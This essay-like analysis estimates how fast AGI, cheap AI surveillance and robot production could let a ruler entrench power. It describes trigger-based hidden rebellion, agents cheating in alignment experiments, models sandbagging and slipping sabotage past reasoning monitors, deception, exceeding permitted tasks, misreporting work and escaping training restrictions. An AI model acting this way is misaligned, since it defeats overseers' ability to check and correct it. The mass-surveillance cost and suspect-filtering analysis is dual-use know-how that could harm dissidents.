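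The last method is to look inside the AI. Behavioural tests could miss a planned rebellion, because the AI could wait for a signal that testers can't produce. For example, it might plan to rebel only when it saw the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. It could check the factors by multiplying them together, but testers couldn't supply them, so it would pass every test. Inspectors who could read its internal calculations might find the plan, or notice that the AI was trying to work out whether it was being tested. They might even be able to change its beliefs so that it was sure it wasn't being tested.

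Nobody can yet understand a whole large neural network in detail. Finnveden and colleagues mention a team at OpenAI that needed a lot of work to understand just a small part of one. Many copies of an AGI might be able to do the same for a whole network. Finnveden and colleagues think a high degree of transparency is more likely than not eventually, if an institution chooses its AIs partly for being easy to understand and is willing to spend a lot on analysing them.

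Resetting, voting and reloading need no new science, but supervising a stronger AI and reading its internals both need research that doesn't exist yet. The first three methods depend on having an original AI with the right goal. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution using all these methods could eliminate nearly all internal drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every possible source of drift.

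### Why testing takes calendar time

Suppose an AI fails in one out of every n trials on average. The chance that it passes N independent trials in a row is (1 − 1/n)^N, which is close to e^(−N/n). This falls to about 5% when N is 3n. So if testers see no failures in 3n trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in n.

Here is how long that would take with 1,000 copies of the AI running at the same time:

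| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed | If a trial lasts an hour | If a trial lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour | 1 year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours | 3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 13 days | 300 years |

With enough chips to run 3,000 copies, the three years in the second row would fall to one year. More copies couldn't reduce it further, because a short trial can show only whether an AI obeys an illegal order today, not whether it would still refuse one after a year of learning from its work.

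Testers could try to simulate the year. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, the speed Davidson and Houlden imagine for automated researchers, could go through a simulated year in 12 days. But the simulation would have to include colleagues who lie, rivals who change their tactics, and inventions that nobody has made yet. It would also have to be realistic enough that the AI couldn't tell it was a simulation. This might be possible for an office job with good records, but it would be much harder for defending a government against people trying to surprise it.

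The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real job. Testing a thousand identical copies on identical inputs gives little more evidence than a single trial. If an AI fails and its developers retrain it, the testers have to start again, because the earlier trials were on a different AI.

Even a low failure rate might be too high. If a government runs 100,000 enforcement AIs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning disloyal in a year, it can expect about 100 to turn disloyal every year. Supervisors would have to catch them, and the testers would have to check how well the supervisors catch them.

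The made-up schedule from earlier allowed 12 months to align and test the AGI, all of which a single year-long trial would use up. If the first version failed at the end of the year and the second passed, the step would take at least 24 months. In the fastest version of the plan, with human police and existing data centres, the total would rise from 18 months to 30, and the government would lose to opponents who need 20 months.

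### How automated alignment research did in 2026

AI might be able to do much of the alignment research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several tests. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best ideas.

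Chen and colleagues took precautions against cheating. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger AI. Another AI read their code before each run, and a method didn't count if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The methods also worked on a test the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and together covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

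This comparison isn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't see how well their ideas worked and then improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so giving agents many more attempts would be cheap.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result offers some hope that each AI can align the next, but the test covered only the same ten problems, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

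Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The reported results include none of the 39. However, Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid getting caught, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

They also warn that the experiments used problems that are quick to measure. Some failures might appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, and finding them reliably could take many long runs. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even with unlimited automated researchers.

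### How OpenAI's newest models did

OpenAI had mixed results with its own models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) gives evidence that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra got about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

But Astra is also harder to monitor. Like other recent models, it writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI uses other software to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes get sabotage past them. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to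 evade the monitors. The company has seen no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary text. Even so, Astra's good test scores are a little less reassuring, because OpenAI is less able to check how the model got them.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on alignment, and in late September OpenAI shelved its planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the problems included carrying on without asking the user, using outside tools when this was unsafe and giving inaccurate accounts of its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy about difficult tasks, and that the company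 had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

A ruler would face the same trade-off, because an enforcer has to be persistent to be useful, but one that never gives up might ignore the limits on its authority. The case also suggests that a developer can't assume the next version of an aligned model will be aligned too. OpenAI did find these problems before the release, but it would have had more trouble detecting them in a model that behaved perfectly until it was in use.

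Safety work has already delayed some of OpenAI's training. The company paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. On 20 September, a model in training got past restrictions that should have kept it offline. According to Mint, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, and The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

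### Could AI solve alignment within months?

The optimistic argument is that AGI would provide an enormous amount of research labour. If five agents can beat experienced researchers in a working day, millions of better ones might find good solutions to every known problem within a few months. They could also do the tedious work of analysing a neural network piece by piece. Companies are already working on this research, so some of it will be finished before AGI arrives.

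The pessimistic argument is that solutions are easier to find than to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of the AIs involved is trying to sabotage it. They point out that people's judgement is unreliable on many alignment research tasks, such as deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about how an AI would behave with control of an army, or combining hundreds of studies that might all share a mistake.

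Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's research mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Training rewards AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes no person would make. For example, an AI might save a test for disloyalty under the name "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment an error might not be discovered until a disloyal AI takes control during an experiment.

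The 2026 results fit this view fairly well. Chen and colleagues' agents did well because a computer could score each attempt within minutes. No such score exists for whether an AI system will remain loyal for a century. AI labour will probably make inventing alignment methods much faster and testing them somewhat faster, but it won't do much to speed up trials that have to run for a year in the real world.

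A ruler who plans to improve the system later doesn't need proof that the first version will stay loyal for a century, though. Frequent resets and human supervisors could make up for some of its weaknesses. With the kind of evidence AI companies rely on today, aligning and testing an AGI might take three to twelve months. If the ruler insisted on a year-long trial and the first version failed it, the work would more likely take two to three years. These are rough guesses, and the ruler might never get good evidence if the methods for supervising stronger AI or reading its internals don't work.

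### Why a ruler might not wait

A ruler who expects opponents to act soon might not wait for good evidence that an AGI has the intended goal. Suppose that if the ruler installs the AGI now, there is a 20% chance that opponents stop the project and a 30% chance that the AGI has the wrong goal. Another year of testing would reduce the risk of a wrong goal to 10% but raise the risk of being stopped to 60%. With these made-up numbers, the ruler gets the intended result 56% of the time by acting now and 36% of the time by waiting. A ruler who cares only about that result would therefore act now, even though this raises the chance of installing an AGI with the wrong goal from 4% to 24%.

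Competition already affects these decisions. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, while Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A government that feared a coup or an invasion would be under much more pressure than these companies.

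An AGI with the wrong goal could still cause lock-in. Suppose a ruler wants an AGI to keep public order, but in training it learned to minimize reports of disorder. It could do this by preventing people from reporting anything. The safeguards would then preserve the wrong goal: error correction would keep it intact, the copies would vote for it, and the original would confirm it whenever anyone asked. If the ruler tried to correct the AGI, it might treat the ruler as another threat to public order. The country would end up under values that no one had chosen.

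This would last only if the AGI were competent. A confused or erratic one would probably make so many mistakes that people could remove it. The ruler could keep a way to shut the AGI down, which would be sensible while its loyalty was in doubt. But anyone who captured or succeeded the ruler could use it too, so the constitution's security would depend on who controlled the shutdown method.

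## Automated surveillance and administration with existing equipment

A government could start watching its opponents far more closely long before it has an AGI it can trust with a constitution. Most of the equipment is already in place. People carry phones, pay by card and walk past cameras, and governments keep records of addresses, taxes and vehicles. According to a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, the United States had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018, and the devices and data streams needed to monitor a whole population already exist.

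Until recently, governments had far more data than they could examine. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* points out that no agency has the staff to watch every camera, compare every payment and read every message. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), computer scientist David Bader says building profiles of millions of Americans used to take an impractical amount of computing and is now trivial.

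AI could also help the police work out what people intend. The writer Hitzig, quoted in the magazine The Argument, calls this spying and distinguishes it from surveillance, which tracks what people do. Cameras and phone records mostly help with surveillance. Software that understands messages could spy on everyone at once, and a ruler who fears a coup cares mainly about intentions.

### How officials stopped a protest with an app

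In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou stopped hundreds of people from protesting by turning their Covid health codes red. These codes, shown in phone apps, were green for people who could move around freely and red for people with Covid and their close contacts. Four small banks in the surrounding province, Henan, had prevented customers from withdrawing their savings since April. In June, many of the customers travelled to Zhengzhou to get their money back or protest outside the banking regulator. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that 1,317 of the banks' customers got red codes.

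Hangzhou's health code app could draw on the population register, a credit database and location records from the three main phone companies (Zhang 2022, *Decoding China’s COVID-19 Health Code Apps*). In Zhengzhou, officials also had the names of the banks' customers, and the city's investigation didn't explain how they got them.

Matching a name to a phone was easy because people had to register for the app with their identity details. According to Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, some customers still had green codes when they reached Zhengzhou, and their codes turned red after officials identified them.

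Two officials then made the decision, and three others carried it out. An AI could have made the same decision by reading the customers' messages and train bookings, perhaps before they left home.

The punishment needed no force, because people had to show a green code to enter stations, restaurants, shopping centres and hospitals. The 446 customers already in Zhengzhou were more or less stuck once their codes turned red. The others were outside the province and saw the red code when they scanned the city's sign-in code from home. A government could use other databases in the same way, by having banks freeze accounts, airlines refuse tickets or licensing offices cancel permits people need for work.

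Police become necessary when people stop obeying. A guard at a station can turn one passenger away, but if a thousand customers had ignored the app and walked to the regulator's office, somebody would have had to block the road to stop them.

One customer told Sixth Tone that her code and those of four relatives turned green again on the day the story spread in the news, and the city later punished all five officials. But three weeks later, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that some customers' codes had turned red again. Many said their codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline. If an AI had made the decisions, fewer people could have refused to carry them out or told a journalist, though the customers would still have noticed.

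### The price of reading everything people say

Reading a transcript of everything everyone says would be cheap. *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026) gives estimates of how much people talk, which the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues based on short recordings of daily life. Their estimate was 15,900 words a day in a 2007 study and had fallen to about 12,700 by 2019.

Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and three English words make roughly four tokens. The 16,000 words a person speaks in a day are therefore about 21,000 tokens, and 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, produce about 7 trillion tokens a day. At $2 per million tokens, reading them all would cost $14 million a day, or about $5 billion a year. A person reading 250 words a minute would need just over an hour to read one day of someone's speech, so the same job would take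 about 44 million full-time readers.

The total depends heavily on the price of the model and on what else it has to do:

| Task | Price per million tokens | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Read everyone's speech | $2 | $5 billion |
| Read everyone's speech | $0.10 | $250 million |
| Write a 100-token note on each person every day | $10 | $120 million |
| Write as many tokens of reasoning as it reads | $10 | $25 billion |
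| Look at 100 million cameras every ten seconds | $0.10 | $30 billion |
| Look at 100 million cameras every ten seconds | $2 | $600 billion |

The $10 price for writing is an assumption. The $30 billion estimate for cameras comes from Dwarkesh Podcast. It assumes 1,000 tokens per image and the ten-cent price of a fairly good model that anybody can download and run. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold every year, as the podcast predicts, watching every American camera would cost about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. A large state could afford to read everyone's speech at today's prices.

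The table leaves out the cost of transcribing audio and assumes that the government already has the recordings. Nobody has a microphone next to every person all day. Phones could serve as microphones, but the government would have to get manufacturers to help or break into hundreds of millions of handsets, and engineers would probably notice the extra battery use and data traffic. Messages, payments and location records are much easier to get because companies already store them. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, the US government can buy a lot of this data in bulk without a warrant.

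### Too many suspects

Identifying a government's serious opponents is harder than reading everyone's messages. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 is a serious opponent, or 3,300 people in a population of 330 million. If an AI catches all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, it will also flag about 330,000 innocent people, who will make up about 99% of its suspects.

That is the result of checking everyone once. If the AI checked everyone every day and its mistakes fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag the equivalent of the whole population in less than three years. If each case took a detective two weeks, a single day's list would keep about 13,000 detectives busy for a year.

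AI could also do much of the detectives' work. For $10, a model charging $2 per million tokens could read five million tokens about a suspect. Doing this for everyone on the list would cost about $3.3 million. Suppose this second check clears 99% of the innocent people and keeps 95% of the real opponents. The list would shrink to 3,300 innocent people and about 3,100 opponents. An equally accurate third check would leave 33 innocent people and nearly 3,000 opponents. Forethought argues that an institution with unchallenged economic power could run loyal AIs that far outnumber everyone else, so it would have plenty of investigators.

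But extra checks, like majority votes among copies of an AI, only help this much if their mistakes are independent. A second AI reading the same records may well make the same mistake as the first about a novelist researching assassinations or a teenager who keeps threatening to blow up parliament. Cheap AI investigators would solve the shortage of detectives, but they would often still lack the evidence they need. For example, someone may have to search a man's shed to find out whether he bought fertiliser for his garden or for a bomb.

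It would also be hard to measure how often the system was wrong, because a government that arrests people for what they might do never learns whether they would have done it. A bank, by comparison, soon learns whether a payment was fraudulent because the customer complains.

Some governments tolerate many false alarms. In Xinjiang, in western China, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data about residents and flags people for investigation. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), a leaked government document, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706, so about two thirds lost their freedom. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials put 2,096 more under preventive surveillance.

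These people can hardly all have been dangerous. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) lists behaviour that could make someone a suspect, including using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to another person and leaving the area without police permission. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the police app and concluded that most of the behaviour the system flags has no clear connection with terrorism.

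But punishing people by mistake can create opponents. If a government punished all 330,000 innocent suspects, and four friends or relatives of each turned against it, it would replace the original 3,300 opponents with 1.3 million new ones. A temporary travel ban would presumably make fewer enemies than detention in a camp, and the government can lift it instantly.

An inaccurate system might still frighten people into obedience. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) argues that surveillance and uncertainty make people censor themselves and conform. It describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a junction, and a large screen showed his name and identity number and labelled him untrustworthy. Other debtors who saw the screen might have changed their plans too.

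### How long governments took to build such systems

China's health codes are the fastest example. Zhang reports that Hangzhou set up a task force on 6 February 2020 and launched its app on 11 February. TechNode's *How China is using QR code apps to contain Covid-19* (2020) reports that over 100 cities were using Alipay's platforms by 20 February. All 31 provincial governments had adopted health codes within 39 days.

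| System | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou health code | task force | launch | 5 days |
| Health codes across China | first launch | adoption by all 31 provinces | 39 days |
| Xinjiang's IJOP | announcement of the contract, March 2016 | training of local officials, February 2017 | 11 months |
| Xinjiang's IJOP | announcement of the contract, March 2016 | thousands of suspects a week, June 2017 | 15 months |
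| India's Aadhaar | first identity number, September 2010 | one billion people, April 2016 | 5 years 7 months |

The health codes spread quickly because almost everything they needed already existed. China had 850 million smartphone owners (Fortune, 2020), and most of them already used Alipay or WeChat, the two apps that carried the codes. *Living in the era of codes* traces Alipay's health code to a system that the app's parent company used to monitor employees returning to work. People also had a strong reason to sign up, because they couldn't go out without a green code.

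The number of users passed 900 million, but sources differ on when. CSIS's *China's Novel Health Tracker* says WeChat's version alone reached that many within a month, while Zhang cites official statistics that give the total for December 2021.

Connecting the local systems took much longer. In March 2020, as Ye reported, the National Health Commission said conditions were "not yet ripe" for a national version. The central government issued common standards in late April and set up a national platform. But Zhao (2022), in *China's Health Code*, found that two years later the provinces were still doing all they could to avoid sharing data with the centre. A ruler who wants to watch the whole country needs that data and records from ministries that may be just as unwilling to share.

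Xinjiang's platform took longer partly because officials had to collect so much data by hand. Human Rights Watch found that the app prompted them to enter details such as a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. Officials also visited homes and asked about exercise equipment and relatives abroad. EFF, a digital rights group, says the system needed a massive amount of manual labour to record the physical world as data.

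Checking the suspects took more labour. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) told local forces to verify them one by one and report within three days. The app also let the government monitor its own staff by scoring officials on how well they did their tasks, which might be its most useful feature to a ruler worried about a coup.

India's Aadhaar, which gives each person a number linked to their fingerprints and irises, took the longest because workers had to scan everyone in person. AI wouldn't have made the scanning much faster.

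These cases suggest that a government with good existing records could have a crude version working in one to three months, with AI writing most of the software. Covering the whole country and all the relevant agencies might take one to two years. If the government had to register people or install cameras first, that could take five years. These are rough guesses. None of the three systems needed AGI, so a government that began early could finish before AGI arrived, in which case surveillance would add nothing to installation time.

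### Who can refuse and who can hide

Companies that supply the AI can slow a government down. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The Hill reports that the company lost its government contract as a result, and that a court case followed over the government's decision to treat it as a national security threat. OpenAI did reach a deal with the Pentagon. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written by an OpenAI researcher on Windows on Theory, says both sides understand that OpenAI's models are not to be used for domestic mass surveillance, including surveillance that relies on data the government buys.

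Such promises may delay mass surveillance by only a year or two. Dwarkesh Podcast forecasts that open models will be good enough for it by late 2027 or 2028, and a government can run those without anyone's permission. Not all AI surveillance depends on the leading companies, either. Schneier on Security cites a report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, journalists and protesters, among others.

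Opponents can also try to hide by leaving their phones at home, borrowing someone else's or using a virtual private network (VPN), which conceals what a person does online. In Xinjiang, police treated these precautions as clues, and even avoiding the front door could count against someone. The app listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including many VPNs and the messaging service WhatsApp. Another leaked document, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), reports a search for people who had repeatedly "disconnected". The search found at least 4,122 who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card in under two years.

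Evading surveillance is a useful clue that someone opposes the government only while few people do it. If a tenth of 330 million people used a VPN to watch foreign television, the police would have 33 million suspects. Ordinary people who value their privacy can therefore protect serious opponents of the government without meaning to, which gives the government a reason to ban such tools before it starts looking for the people who use them.

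The most careful opponents would probably escape detection for some time by meeting in person and writing nothing down. But they would find it much harder to recruit strangers or organise a national strike. If organising takes them 30 months instead of 20, the government gains ten months even if it never identifies them.

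## Manufacturing robots and autonomous weapons

A thousand people can ignore a red code on their phones and keep walking down a road until someone blocks it. A ruler who doubts that the police would block it needs machines that can. Copying software takes seconds, but building robots takes longer because each one needs metal, motors and batteries, and perhaps a new factory to make it.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how long scaling up production would take if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them was almost unlimited. The estimates assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, without superhuman AI to plan the factories or robots to help build them. They therefore show what today's industry could do with excellent robot software. Production might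 grow faster with AGI in charge.

### What factories make now

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged "robot dogs") | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling time for humanoids. Doubling is easy when starting from a few thousand robots, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't do much useful work. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, since customers already use them for inspection, security and surveillance. The cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

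Humanoid production has grown even faster in 2026. An official quoted in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) said China made over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and expected to pass 100,000 by year's end. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives lower counts for the same six months. It cites two estimates of worldwide shipments, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. Some of the gap may be robots that factories had made but not yet shipped. Even the lowest count is higher than Epoch's figure for the whole of 2025.

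The Chinese company PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in only two weeks, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At that pace it would make 130,000 a year. But these are companion robots for homes and shops, with prices starting at about $3,000, and they would be unsuitable for police or military work. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) notes that few humanoids do economically valuable work so far and reports a market forecast of only 500,000 humanoids a year by 2030.

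### How quickly wartime factories expanded

That forecast assumes nothing dramatic happens. To see what a sudden rush of demand could do, Denain and Rivière looked at how much yearly production of other goods grew before and after a shock:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
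| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65 times |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7 times |

In the cases judged most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened to robot production, output of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and output of drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

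They then imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of wartime growth would raise that to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Demand for a machine that can replace a worker could be much stronger than demand for tanks, which would favour faster growth. On the other hand, wartime governments could order car companies to stop making cars.

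### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière's final estimate for humanoids is lower because of two practical limits, one of which is the time it takes to build a factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and a robot factory in China could probably be ready in six to nine months with unlimited funding. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant is faster. Ford switched one in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

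Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. That is a small workforce for a large country, and most of the workers could train during construction.

The other limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. Building that many would take every reducer made, but other machines need them too. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the supply.

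Reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, are much easier to make than computer chips because making them doesn't require clean rooms and needs only micrometre precision. Existing plans should roughly quadruple output by 2030, and a rush of demand might increase it 10 to 30 times. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each, though robots guarding checkpoints may not need such hands.

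Given these limits, Denain and Rivière judge that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year.

### How many robots that adds up to

A ruler would care how many robots exist, and the yearly rate doesn't show this directly. If production grows smoothly from a rate of R₀ to a rate of R₁ over T years, the total made in that time is

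T × (R₁ − R₀) ÷ ln(R₁ ÷ R₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from 200,000 humanoids a year, three years of growth to 3 million a year gives 3 × 2.8 million ÷ ln(15), or about 3.1 million robots. But Denain and Rivière expect manufacturers to spend much of the first year building capacity. The last column shows the totals if production stays at 200,000 for that year and then grows smoothly for two:

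| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Total after three years of smooth growth | Total if the first year is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 million | 3.1 million | 2.3 million |
| 5 million | 4.5 million | 3.2 million |
| 10 million | 7.5 million | 5.2 million |
| 15 million | 10.3 million | 7.1 million |

If production grew smoothly to 3 million robots a year, factories would make nearly two thirds of the total in the final year, so a ruler who needed robots after 18 months would have far fewer than half of the total.

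A country of 330 million people might have 2.2 million police officers and soldiers, or one for every 150 people, each working about 2,000 hours a year. A robot that hardly ever stopped could work nearly 8,760 hours, so about 500,000 equally capable robots could cover the same hours. By that measure, even 1.5 million humanoids would be more than enough.

However, the table's figures are for the whole world. A government that got a tenth of the 3.1 million robots would have 310,000. A robot's ability to work long hours also matters less when many places need policing at once. If crowds gather in 40 cities on the same afternoon, a robot in one city can't help in the other 39.

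### Drones could be ready much sooner

Existing factories can already mass-produce drones. Ukraine's president says his country makes 10 million a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). If he is right, Ukraine makes more drones in a day than the world made humanoids in all of 2025. A Ukrainian serviceman expects the country to make 8 to 9 million drones of one type alone in 2026, the small attack drones that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera (UA.News, 2026).

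The people making these claims have an interest in sounding strong, but purchases have also risen steeply. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that the ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Denain and Rivière's estimate that the war raised worldwide growth to only 1.32 times a year may therefore be too low for a country fighting for its survival. They think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030.

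Turning a drone into an autonomous weapon, one that chooses and attacks targets without a person controlling it, mostly takes software. Once someone had reliable software, they could load it onto new drones and many existing ones with good enough processors. The number of trained pilots would no longer limit how many drones could fly at once.

Drones are already good at stopping people from gathering. The serviceman says Russian assault groups used to number in the dozens and now often consist of a few people, because Ukrainian commanders can watch them on screens and quickly send attack drones. A ruler could threaten mutinous troops or a convoy in the same way. But a small drone can't search a house, hold a prisoner or check papers at a station, and its battery soon runs out. A ruler whose drones can only watch or kill must either let a protest continue or massacre the protesters.

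A ruler's opponents could also build drones. Ukraine's drone industry began in small workshops with no proper production lines, and rebels could set up similar workshops. Drones would give the state a lasting advantage only if the ruler controlled the supply of motors, explosives and chips, or had good defences against drones.

### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots could build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar explore it in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect growth to come in three stages.

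In the earliest stage, AI directs human workers. Each worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and AI would watch the job and explain what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar think this could make workers about twice as productive, and that better management could raise their companies' output about threefold. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might also double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase physical output twelvefold, which they round down to tenfold.

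A tenfold increase in output seems too high for the first few years. Better instructions won't get ten times as many parts out of a machine that already runs for two shifts a day, and some of the best companies do well because they own better machines. But even if AI only doubled the output of existing reducer factories, the world could make gears for a million humanoids a year without new factories or machines.

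In the next stage, robots run the factories and build new ones. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would then double in about a year.

One way to estimate how quickly manufacturing capacity could double is to compare the value of factories with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints "bn", which must be a slip.) If all that production went into new buildings and equipment, matching the existing stock would take 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). AI managers might speed this up by two to four times, cutting the doubling time to between six months and a year. This estimate is generous, because a factory that makes biscuits can't easily switch to making cranes.

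The other method calculates how soon a robot could pay for another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with expert direction, do twice as much in each, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If a robot costs $100,000 to make, it could pay for another in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 of a year, or five months. The note's summary table inverts this fraction and the one for factories, which would make expensive robots multiply faster than cheap ones.

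Even after existing robots have earned the price of new ones, somebody still has to build the factories that make them. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the five months to between one and two years, then shorten that to about a year because AI would replace the human designers and managers who account for part of a robot's cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that outside investors could pay for robots long before existing robots had earned the money, in which case only the speed of construction would limit growth.

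Davidson and Hadshar are less definite about the real world, suggesting a doubling time of about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Growth should speed up as manufacturers get more practice. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take 18 months in total, and the three after that would take nine months.

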